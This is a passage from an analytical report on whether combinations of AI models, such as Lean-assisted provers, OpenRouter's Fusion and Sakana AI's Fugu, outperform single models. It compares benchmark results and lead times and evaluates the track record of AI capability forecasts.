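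Some of these results owed less to a single model than the announcements suggest. For First Proof, a set of research problems posed to test AI, OpenAI passed work back and forth between an internal model and ChatGPT, which helped with verification and style. For some problems, people picked the best of a few attempts, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured a formula in theoretical physics and a newer internal model proved it. In each case the two models had separate jobs, though they came from one developer and probably shared much of their training.

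### Is a model that writes its own Lean proofs a combination?

The case for "yes" starts with Lean being a separate program with a different kind of strength. Computational Complexity (2026) recounts that Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that code is correct, long before language models could write proofs. Its kernel is small, and other programs can recheck the proofs it accepts. Lean can guarantee that a proof is correct, which a language model cannot do, so the pair fits the definition of a neurosymbolic system.

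OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 October papers over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). That is a low rate for roughly 400 unchecked papers, but a checker would have caught the errors before publication.

The case for "no" is that the model writes nearly all of the proof. A combination, as defined earlier, joins systems that can each attempt part of the task, and Lean mostly checks what the model has written. Lean can finish routine steps by itself, such as simple inequalities, but a calculator can also do routine steps. More than half of the October papers had no Lean code, and OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad model worked without any tools, so those models did not depend on a checker when they wrote their proofs. Lean is also free, and any developer can add it to a new model on the day the model comes out, so the pairing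 has no lead time.

One way to judge whether a system is a hybrid is to imagine it without Lean. AlphaProof could not make moves or learn, so it is a hybrid in the full sense. The 2026 models would still produce most of their proofs, although they may depend on Lean more than this suggests if OpenAI used Lean's feedback in training. When forecasting which problems AI can solve, it is therefore reasonable to treat a current model with Lean as a single system.

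A forecast of when people can rely on AI proofs without reading them should consider the combination of the AI, Lean and a human reader. Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the formal statement is the intended theorem. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In a set of 290 October results with Lean code, the code for around 38 did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. For example, the code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, proves one of the paper's corollaries instead.

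In 2024, experts had to translate problems into Lean before AlphaProof could start. Models can now write the translations, and people check them instead, which can take longer. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's main library. Axiom's system has proved the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, and confirming the formal statement requires checking about 5,600 lines of essential definitions.

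## Commercial multi-model systems of 2026

By mid-2026 companies were selling combinations of language models that customers could use as if they were one model. Two examples are Fusion, from OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models, and Fugu, from Sakana AI. Both spare customers the work of connecting models, which is one of the transaction costs the patchwork hypothesis depends on. Both companies compared their products with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026.

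### How Fusion writes an answer

Fusion resembles Mixture-of-Agents, with an added step for comparing the answers. Thomas (2026), in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion*, describes three stages:

1. A panel of models answers the question in parallel. Each model can search the web and open pages.
2. A judge model reads all the answers and lists where they agree, where they contradict each other, what only one of them noticed and what they missed.
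3. The model that the customer called writes the final answer from this analysis.

OpenRouter tested Fusion on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks in ten areas, including law, medicine and finance. Each task has about 39 marking criteria, some of which subtract marks for errors such as dangerous medical advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked every answer three times, on a scale up to 100.

In May 2026 a panel of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 66.0, against 60.4 for GPT-5.5, the best single model. Three cheap models scored 63.8 together, although the best of them scored only 42.0 alone. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored only 43.5 alone, to the first panel left its score almost unchanged, at 65.9. The larger panel gained 2.4 points on academic questions but lost 2.7 on general knowledge. This result fits Li and colleagues' finding that a weaker member can cancel the benefit of variety.

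The cheap panel's gain of almost 22 points shrank to 4.4 when OpenRouter repeated the tests in June. In *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, Thomas reported that two of the cheap models now scored much higher alone. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 40.6 to 60.3, and Kimi K2.6 from 27.3 to 53.7. The panel, this time with Claude Opus 4.8 writing the final answer, scored 64.7, compared with 60.3 for DeepSeek, its best member. Thomas did not explain why the single scores had changed. OpenRouter had blocked web pages containing DRACO's marking criteria, which models had been finding by accident, but that should have lowered scores.

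### A second model or a second pass?

In June OpenRouter also fused a model with itself, which helps separate the benefit of mixing models from the benefit of trying twice. Opus 4.8 wrote the final answer for every panel.

| Models | DRACO score |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.0 |
| Fable 5 alone | 65.3 |
| Opus 4.8 twice | 65.5 |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 67.6 |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3 |
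| Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | 69.0 |

Fusing two answers from Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points over a single answer. Replacing one of the two with an answer from GPT-5.5 gained another 2.1. About three quarters of the total gain therefore came from generating a second answer and fusing the two, which needs only one model.

The remaining 2.1 points could be due to chance. TrustedRouter, a competing company, ran the same six single models on DRACO for its *New SOTA* (2026). Its scores differed from OpenRouter's by about two points on average, and by 3.6 for Kimi K2.6.

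TrustedRouter also found that the score of its five-model panel depended heavily on which model wrote the final answer. The panel scored 70.6 when Opus 4.8 wrote it but 62.2 when GPT-5.5 did, slightly below the 63.0 that GPT-5.5 scored alone. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Opus 4.8 when each worked alone, so choosing the writer by single-model scores would have meant choosing the worse one. TrustedRouter attributes the panel's success to disagreement among its models, but reports no comparison with a panel of five answers from Opus 4.8.

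Fable 5 gained 3.7 points when paired with GPT-5.5, but again OpenRouter did not report a score for the model fused with itself. If self-fusion helped Fable 5 as much as it helped Opus 4.8, Fable 5 would score 72.0, more than any of the panels. Fable 5's scores also cover only 93 tasks, because its content filters blocked the other seven. Opus 4.8 fused with itself roughly matched Fable 5, so customers could reach Fable 5's level on this test without mixing models.

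Thomas says Fusion is not a drop-in replacement for Fable 5, whose main strength is in long tasks that DRACO does not include. For coding, OpenRouter suggests having one model do the routine work and call Fusion only for hard questions, such as how to structure a program.

### How Sakana AI trains Fugu

Fugu and Fugu Ultra are language models that direct larger ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) explains how the company trains the two Fugu models.

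Fugu is a router based on Trinity, an earlier Sakana AI system that chose a model and assigned it the role of thinker, worker or verifier. Fugu does not assign roles. It reads the request and scores each model in the pool without generating text, so it chooses quickly. It can choose again at every turn of a long task.

To train Fugu, Sakana AI first ran every model several times on questions with known answers. It then converted each model's average success rate r into a target probability:

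target for a model = e^(r/τ) ÷ (sum of e^(r/τ) over all models)

The number τ controls how strongly the targets favour the best model. If three models solve a question 80%, 60% and 20% of the time, and τ is 0.2, the targets are about 71%, 26% and 3.5%. Fugu learns to match these targets, which contain more information than the name of the best model.

Next, Sakana AI trained Fugu on whole coding tasks. The company repeatedly made slightly altered versions of Fugu, tested them and blended the most successful into the next version. Whole tasks can reveal weaknesses that don't show up on single questions. For example, a model may plan well but edit files unreliably.

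Fugu Ultra is based on the Conductor, another Sakana AI system, and writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step contains an instruction, the name of the model that will carry it out, and a list of the earlier results that model may read. Each model sees only the results on its list because later models otherwise tend to follow the first model's approach. During training, a plan scores 0 if a program can't parse it, 0.5 if it leads to a wrong answer and 1 if it leads to a right one. Training makes a plan more likely if it scores higher than other plans for the same question.

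Fugu Ultra can therefore use a different method for each question. It sent one question, about a computer game, to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which answered separately. Gemini got a statistic wrong and GPT-5.5 misapplied a rule, but a second copy of Gemini combined the correct parts into a correct answer. Selecting one of the two original answers would have failed because both were wrong. Sakana AI picked this example, so it does not show how often fusion produces a correct answer from wrong ones.

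### Fugu against the models in its pool

Sakana AI compared both products with three members of the pool on 11 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Fugu Ultra | Fugu | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 93.2 | 92.9 | 88.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
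| LiveCodeBench Pro (harder programming) | 90.8 | 87.8 | 88.4 (GPT-5.5) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) |
| CharXiv Reasoning (charts) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 84.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.7 | 60.1 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| τ³ Banking (customer service) | 20.6 | 21.7 | 20.6 (Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) |
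| Long Context Reasoning | 73.3 | 74.7 | 74.3 (GPT-5.5) |
| MRCRv2 (finding details in long texts) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) |

Fugu Ultra beat all three models on seven benchmarks, tied the best of them on one and lost to the best on three. It averaged 74.4, compared with 70.5 for GPT-5.5, the single model with the highest average. Using the best model for each benchmark would have averaged 72.8. Someone could therefore get about 60% of Fugu Ultra's advantage over GPT-5.5 by knowing which model suits each kind of task. The rest comes from finer choices or extra work.

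Fugu averaged 71.9, lower than the average from using the best model for each benchmark. Its largest shortfall was on SWE-Bench Pro, where it scored about the same as GPT-5.5 even though Opus 4.8, which was in its pool, scored ten points higher. Like the routers that Chen tested, Fugu did not always select the best model available to it.

Most of the single-model scores come from the models' developers or from public leaderboards, so differences in testing may account for some of the gains. The clearest case is LiveCodeBench, where Fugu Ultra has its largest lead, 4.7 points. Sakana AI graded Fugu Ultra after correcting a software fault that had caused some valid programs to be rejected, but took the other models' scores from an outside leaderboard. *Sakana Fugu*, the company's announcement of the beta test, reports the same 93.2% for Fugu Ultra but 92.4% for Opus 4.6, a lead of only 0.8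 points. The comparison on LiveCodeBench Pro is fairer because Sakana AI ran all the models itself, and Fugu Ultra led by 2.4 points.

Sakana AI did not compare Fugu Ultra with a single model given the same number of attempts. In OpenRouter's tests, a second pass by one model provided most of the gain, so repeated attempts could also explain most of Fugu Ultra's gain. OpenRouter's figures are more informative on this point because its panels and single models had the same tools and marker.

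In another test, AI agents repeatedly edited the code that trains a small language model and kept any change that lowered its prediction error. Fugu Ultra's average error over three runs of 123 experiments each was 0.9774 (standard deviation 0.0019), compared with 0.9781 (standard deviation 0.0011) for the best single model. Sakana AI presents this as an initial demonstration that a combination can beat any individual model, but the ranges overlap and the difference is about half its standard error.

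Fugu Ultra had a much clearer lead at writing a program that recovers the reading order of characters scattered across old Japanese letters. It scored 0.776 out of 1, while the best single model scored 0.642 and Fugu 0.473. The test used only 25 pages, which Sakana AI had an expert annotate.

### How long the leads lasted

The leads that can be dated were short.

| Combination | Score | Single model that reached a similar level | Lead time |
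|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu Ultra beta, April 2026 | 54.2% on SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.5 (58.6%), 23 April | little or none |
| Fusion with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 29 May | 66.0 on DRACO | Fable 5 (65.3), 9 June | about 11 days |
| Fugu Ultra, 22 June | 73.7% on SWE-Bench Pro | Fable 5, 9 June | none |
| Fugu Ultra, 22 June | 95.5% on GPQA-Diamond | a model in OpenAI's September table (96.0%) | at most about three months |

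The DRACO lead depends on treating a gap of 0.7 points as a tie. The blog post *This AI conductor just beat Claude Fable 5* says, without giving a score, that Fable 5 was already ahead on SWE-Bench Pro when Fugu Ultra came out. *Fugu blends models task by task* reports that Fugu and Fugu Ultra both beat Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench, so which system was ahead depended on the task. Humanity's Last Exam can't be used to measure a lead time, because Fugu Ultra worked without tools, while the September scores for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were with tools.

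Sakana AI has since updated Fugu Ultra. Its *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reported gains of up to 7.9 points over the first version and said v1.1 beat Fable 5 on complex coding and reasoning. Nobody had independently verified those figures when The Decoder published *Sakana claims its AI model router Fugu Ultra v1.1 now beats Fable*.

Version 2.0 had the best or joint-best score on five of eight benchmarks, according to Sakana AI's product page, although its pool did not include Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. This is some evidence that combinations can keep up as single models improve. But Sakana AI chose the benchmarks, and one of the five is its own internal test. None of the five appeared in the June comparison, so these results do not show whether the earlier leads lasted. Anthropic and OpenAI released newer models in November 2026.

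Early users were less impressed than the benchmark scores would suggest. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) collected their reports in June. The AI researcher Ethan Mollick found that Fugu Ultra took 30 minutes on his usual coding tests and produced worse results than Fable. Several developers thought it was good at reviewing code, about level with Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. In one user's test of building a simple game, Fugu Ultra took 22 minutes and cost $7.32, while Opus 4.8 took 79 minutes and cost $37.85, but the user preferred Opus 4.8's game. These are single attempts at a few tasks, so they are weak evidence of average performance, but they cover work that the published benchmarks may miss.

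### Will networks of models always lead?

In *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again* (June 2026), the AI researcher Andrew Trask argues that no single company's model will ever again be the most capable AI system. Trask starts from the theory of ensembles and claims that a well-weighted combination of models is almost always more accurate than its members. If a company builds a stronger model, a network of models can add it and become stronger still. Trask calls this the Hydra effect and compares it to the early internet, which grew more powerful with each mainframe computer that joined.

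Trask cites OpenRouter's June results and reports an earlier experiment in which a combination of models scored in the low 50s on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam. Trask also argues that cheap models can do much of the work and that a router can find the right one. Trask accepts that a combination takes longer to begin answering, but expects it to write just as fast once it starts.

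The Hydra effect is sound in principle because a combination can always send every question to its best member, but Fugu on SWE-Bench Pro and TrustedRouter's panel with GPT-5.5 as the writer both did worse than their best members.

Extra computing is a bigger problem for the argument that no single company can lead. Trask counts Opus 4.8 fused with itself as a combination that reaches Fable 5's level, but Anthropic could sell that without any other company's models. If most of the gain comes from running a model twice, the company with the best model can do the same and keep its lead. Only the gain from combining different developers' models supports the argument, and in OpenRouter's test that gain was 2.1 points.

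The evidence on cost is more favourable. OpenRouter's cheap panel came within a point of Fable 5 on DRACO at half the cost, although it relied on Opus 4.8 to write the answer. Sakana AI also sells Fugu Max, which combines many open and specialised models. The company says Fugu Max's output is priced 40% to 60% below that of three single models, including Claude Sonnet 5, and that it offers a better trade-off between cost and performance on seven of ten benchmarks. Thomas says a call to Fusion often takes two to three times as long as an ordinary one.

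The Hydra effect also requires access to the new model. Sakana AI needs about two weeks to add one to Fugu's pool, according to The Decoder. If every model were available, a single model's lead would therefore last only a couple of weeks. But Fugu Ultra's first pool left out Fable 5 because it was not publicly accessible. The US government had restricted access to it, and Sakana AI cited those export controls when promoting Fugu, since a pool can switch to other models if one becomes unavailable. Switching keeps the service running but does not replace the missing model's abilities. A reader of Trask's post warned that developers could also forbid customers from combining their models with others.

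Access to the newest models matters more when models improve in large steps. On SWE-Bench Pro, Anthropic's reported score rose from 53.4% for Opus 4.6 to 69.2% for Opus 4.8, a gain of almost 16 points. Fugu Ultra's lead over the best member of its pool was 0.8 points in April and 4.5 in June. A combination without the newest model could therefore fall well behind that model. Developers also use some of their strongest models before releasing them, as OpenAI did for the unit distance problem, and outside companies can't add those models to their pools.

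## The record of forecasts, and how to allow for combination

Many forecasts of AI progress use Epoch AI's Capabilities Index or METR's time horizons. Both give one number to each individual model, so forecasters who rely on them can miss what models can do in combination.

### What the index and the time horizons measure

Epoch AI explains that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses a method from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. Its units are arbitrary. The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

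METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's tasks range from small computer operations to machine-learning research, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the horizon's doubling time at about 3.6 months.

Neither Epoch AI nor METR appears to have published a score for a combination of separately built systems. Both test models with tools and scaffolds, so their trends include gains from those but not from adding another developer's model. The index's formula could score a combination such as a router the same way it scores a model, given results on enough benchmarks.

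A time horizon could misrepresent a combination of AI systems. METR fits the whole curve of success against task length with only two parameters, so doing better on the longest tasks can lower a system's 80% horizon. A combination that solved more very long tasks might then appear less reliable on shorter ones. METR also reports no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short. The reported horizons would therefore barely reflect gains in reliability near 100%, which a good checker could provide.

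A combination of systems might also appear to produce a jump by chance. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the relevant range of lengths in METR's older task set, so solving one or two more could raise a model's time horizon considerably.

### The odds on an Olympiad gold medal

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the risks of advanced AI, discussed how soon an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Christiano recorded their predictions in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would do it by 2025 under the contest's time limits, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Two single models each reached the gold threshold in July 2025, and Christiano agreed that the prediction had come true.

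Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years. The hardest problem was normally Problem 6, but it was Problem 3 if Problem 6 was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics. That exception applied in 2024, so AlphaProof's solution to Problem 6 did not count, and neither AlphaProof nor AlphaGeometry2 solved Problem 3. In 2025, both gold-level models failed Problem 6. Christiano's more confident prediction therefore seems to have held.

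As Christiano noted, there was almost no single-system trend to extend, so neither forecast extended one. One reader, a former IMO silver medallist, did reason from a combination, arguing that a dedicated geometry program could earn 14 points in a year with two geometry problems. Gold would then require solving an easy combinatorics problem and one or two medium-difficulty problems in algebra or number theory. The reader thought specialised methods might score 35 points on the 2015 paper without being able to solve the hardest problem.

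The 2024 pair partly followed this plan, with a geometry specialist earning 7 of the pair's 28 points. The reader was also right that winning gold would be easier than solving the hardest problem. The forecast correctly predicted the result but not the method, because general models won the gold medals without a geometry specialist.

Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave similar or lower odds in 2022. The 169 participants included experts in relevant fields and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their predictions with what happened.

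| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

These figures are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened. Across all 38 questions with known answers, including those on climate and biological weapons, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Some questions were about quantities that change slowly, which favours such a rule. Even so, the result means that people need a good reason to depart from a trend.

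### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of predictions with events and found that most had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that it would have worked well to take what those leaders predicted within six months and expect it in six to 18 months instead.

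Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters, but two of the predictions were still far too low. In August 2025, Todd expected the best score on FrontierMath to reach 32% by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Todd also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but the best model had already scored 53% a year before that. Todd did better on METR's 80% time horizon. Most forecasters expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd predicted six hours, which seemed on track in October.

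Todd gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd often chose a number halfway between the slow and fast trends. Todd also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. When progress follows a log curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%. The index's formula supports this because it uses log-odds, the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate. Log-odds rise by 0.71 from 2% to 4% and by 0.81 from 10% to 20%, but by only 0.20 from 10% to 12%.

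Forecasts over a shorter period were more accurate. Epoch AI reported that in a survey of predictions for 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median was also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. It was too low on OSWorld, a test of computer use (60% against an actual 72.6%), and 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, described AI taking over AI research within two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that its measurable quantities were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, changes that the scenario predicted would take ten months would take about 15. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026)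 lists four settled predictions that failed, all of which overestimated how fast AI would progress. One was that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site collects the most prominent predictions, so it does not represent forecasters in general.

### What caused the misses?

Single models achieved most of the results that surprised forecasters, so ignoring combinations cannot be the main reason their forecasts were late.

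| Forecast | Outcome | Likely cause of the miss |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025, 2.3% to 16% | two single models, July 2025 | faster single models |
| MATH, MMLU and QuALITY | language models scored higher than expected | faster single models |
| FrontierMath, 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | faster single models, and probably corrections to the test |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | faster single models |
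| 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 | faster single models or better scaffolds |
| A problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem, about 2054 | solved in September 2026 | cannot tell |

METR's score does not separate a better model from a better scaffold, but neither explanation involves a second developer's model.

The last row comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of that kind was 2054. Todd had put the chance at 7% by December 2027. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Faster progress in single models is a more likely explanation than combination, given the unit distance result and the ten open problems that single models had already solved. But OpenAI had passed work between two of its models on the First Proof problems, so a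 second model could have helped even if an announcement credits only one.

One Olympiad prediction depends on combination. Christiano gave about a 20% chance of bronze or silver. In 2024 AlphaProof alone scored enough for bronze, and together with AlphaGeometry 2 it scored enough for silver. A forecaster asking "Will AI reach a silver score in 2024?" would have needed to specify whether a pair of systems counts and whether it may spend three days on a problem.

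Forecasters could still have used union coverage as an early sign of how single models would do on FrontierMath. In October 2025, two months after Todd's forecast of 32%, existing models had together solved 57% of the problems, and single models later passed that level. Using union coverage this way does not require anyone to build a combination.

### Earlier ways to price a gain

Researchers have tried before to express an improvement in units that a forecaster can use. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's training compute to match the benefit of some other improvement. The calculation has four steps:

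1. Train a model with compute C and measure its score.
2. Add the improvement, such as a web browser, and measure the new score.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that would reach the new score without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Toolformer, a small language model with a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain from the tools was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results, so they could often find only lower bounds like this one. Most of the improvements they studied were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase.

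The closest examples to combination involve choosing among many answers. Having a trained verifier pick the best of 100 answers gave a compute-equivalent gain above 26 on a mathematics test, but the system took about 200 times as much compute to run. Agents built from copies of one model gave a gain above 10 on a programming test and took about 80 times as much compute to run. The compute-equivalent gain excludes the compute used to run a system, so it does not compare systems on equal compute budgets.

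A forecaster can convert the gain into time by assuming a growth rate for training compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, a gain of 5 equals log 5 ÷ log 4 = 1.16 years of growth, or about 14 months. Recent leads of commercial combinations such as Fugu have been much shorter, partly because developers can usually add the same tool or method to their next model instead of catching up through training compute alone. Davidson and colleagues also warn that many gains apply only to narrow fields, and that nobody knew how several gains would combine.

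Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, predicted gains from existing models instead of training new ones. They compared 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks. One underlying factor, roughly general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three factors explained about 97%. They then fitted a formula of this form:

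log-odds of success on a new task = weighted sum of the factors + constant

Within each family, the factors rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent. They also used weak models to predict the gains that stronger models would get from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, and from a vote among one model's answers.

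The vote is the most relevant result because it shows that the gain from combining answers can change predictably as models improve. Someone could repeat the exercise with votes or routers over several models at each date. But the formula gives the same prediction for any two models with the same factor scores, even if they fail on different questions. Benchmark averages do not show which questions each model fails, so a good fit to them cannot show that combining models is useless.

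Newer work has improved parts of this approach, but none of these methods predicts when a working combination of models will reach a capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put models on a scale that can also reveal an acceleration, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) improved the index's uncertainty estimates. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* scores models on four skills instead of one, which could help a forecaster find complementary models. Lu and colleagues priced whole pools of models but stressed that their perfect selector is not a system anyone could run.

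### A procedure for adjusting a forecast

For selection, a forecaster can make the adjustment with Chen's ceiling and a trend:

1. Choose a set of questions and a budget. Give the best single system that whole budget, including repeated attempts if they help, and measure its score.
2. Run every system on every question and calculate the joint failure rate, β.
3. Build a router or vote that costs no more than the single system, test it on new questions and calculate its realised share.
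4. Multiply the realised share by the gap between the best single score and 1 − β. This is the captured gain. Add it to the best single score.
5. Divide the captured gain by the yearly rise in the best single score, in the same units, and multiply by 12.

The last two steps are:

captured gain = realised share × (1 − β − best single score)

months ahead = 12 × captured gain ÷ yearly rise

On MATH-500, Chen found that the best single system scored 83.6%, while at least one system solved 94.8% of the problems, a gap of 11.2 percentage points. Capturing 10% of that gap would raise the score by 1.1 points to 84.7%, and capturing 50% would raise it by 5.6 points to 89.2%.

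The uncertainty in β affects the gain less than the choice between these two shares does. Chen's 95% interval for β runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, so the gap could be from 8.3 to 13.4 points. At a realised share of 50%, the gain would be 4.2 to 6.7 points.

In most evidence on trained selectors, including Chen's first router, the realised share is closer to 10%. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) reports 78.8% for the best model, 79.7% for a trained selector and 90.3% for union coverage, which gives a realised share of 8%. The paper reports that the selector recovered 36% of the gap because it measures from the majority vote, which scored 73.7%, rather than from the best model. A forecaster who applied 36% to the gap above the best model would overstate the captured gain more than fourfold.

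A share of 50% or more is realistic if a program can check the answers, as with the pools of geometry provers.

Part of the gap on MATH-500 may also be due to luck, which no router can exploit. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* estimated this part at 3.5 percentage points on MATH-500, 0.4 on easier mathematics and 5.1 on GPQA-Diamond, using 30 answers from each of 11 models to every question. Chen's pool was different, but if the same 3.5 points applied, the gap available to a router would be 7.7 points instead of 11.2. A router that realised 10% of that gap would gain 0.8 points, and one that realised 50% would gain 3.8.

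### From percentage points to months

Scores on a test flatten as they approach 100%, so MATH-500 has no steady yearly rise to divide by. The index has one, but a percentage point on a test is not a point on the index. The index's formula gives the conversion:

index points gained = rise in log-odds ÷ α

Here α is the slope of the benchmark's curve. Epoch AI's published curves imply a slope of about 0.20 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. If the slope for MATH-500 lies between these values and the index rises 14 points a year, the example works out as follows.

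| Realised share | Adjusted score | Rise in log-odds | Index points | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84.7% | 0.08 | 0.4–1.0 | 0.4–0.9 |
| 50% | 89.2% | 0.48 | 2.4–5.9 | 2.0–5.1 |

At a realised share of 10%, the combination is less than a month ahead, which no forecaster could distinguish from error in the trend.

The conversion is simpler when the gain is already in index points. Suppose one model scores 170 in mathematics and 160 in software engineering, and another scores the reverse. Each averages 165. A router only has to recognise the field to score 170 in both, a gain of 5 points. The index rises 14 points a year, so the gain equals 5 ÷ 14 × 12 = 4.3 months of progress.

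Leading models differed less than this in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A router between them would have averaged 168.5, which is 1.5 points above GPT-6 Astra alone and equivalent to about 1.3 months of progress. This is a rough estimate from only two fields, and it assumes the two indexes rise at the same rate as the main one.

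### Where the procedure fails

The 2024 Olympiad provides a rough test of the procedure. The best single system scored 21 points and the pair scored 28. A year later the best single score was 35, a rise of 14 points, so the procedure converts the pair's seven-point advantage into a six-month lead. The pair's actual lead was at most 12 months over any single model and at least eight months over released ones. Six months is therefore possible for the unreleased models but too short for the released ones, which were far below AlphaProof in 2024, so its trend did not apply to them. Nobody could have made this calculation in 2024, because it uses the 2025 score.

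The procedure does not work for pipelines. Union coverage for AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine and GPT-4 was no higher than the engine's own score of 14 problems, so the procedure predicts no gain, but AlphaGeometry solved 25. To forecast a pipeline's performance, a forecaster has to measure how often each system succeeds at each step and how reliable the handoffs are, or build the pipeline and test it.

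Tools create a risk of counting the same gain twice, so a combination and the single system it is compared with need the same tools. Suppose a model scores 60% alone and 66% with web search, and a combination of models with web search scores 67%. The gain from combination is one point, not seven. If developers tested their models with search, the trend for single systems already includes its benefit. The same applies to Lean and better scaffolds.

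A forecaster could also mistakenly add the lead more than once. If combinations stay four months ahead of single models, they reach every future level of capability four months early, but the lead does not grow by four months each year. It shrinks if developers train the next model to do what the combination did.

The number of months of progress that a gain represents also depends on the slope of the trend, which may be changing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's main estimate as roughly twice the rate of progress between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. If those multiples applied to a trend of 14 points a year, a 5-point gain would equal 3.3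 months of progress at the low end, 2.1 at the central estimate and 1.4 at the high end. The estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Time horizons have the same problem. METR first estimated that they doubled every seven months. When it changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. A combination that doubled the best model's horizon would have been equal to 5.4 months of progress on the old tasks and 4.3 on the new ones, although the models were the same.

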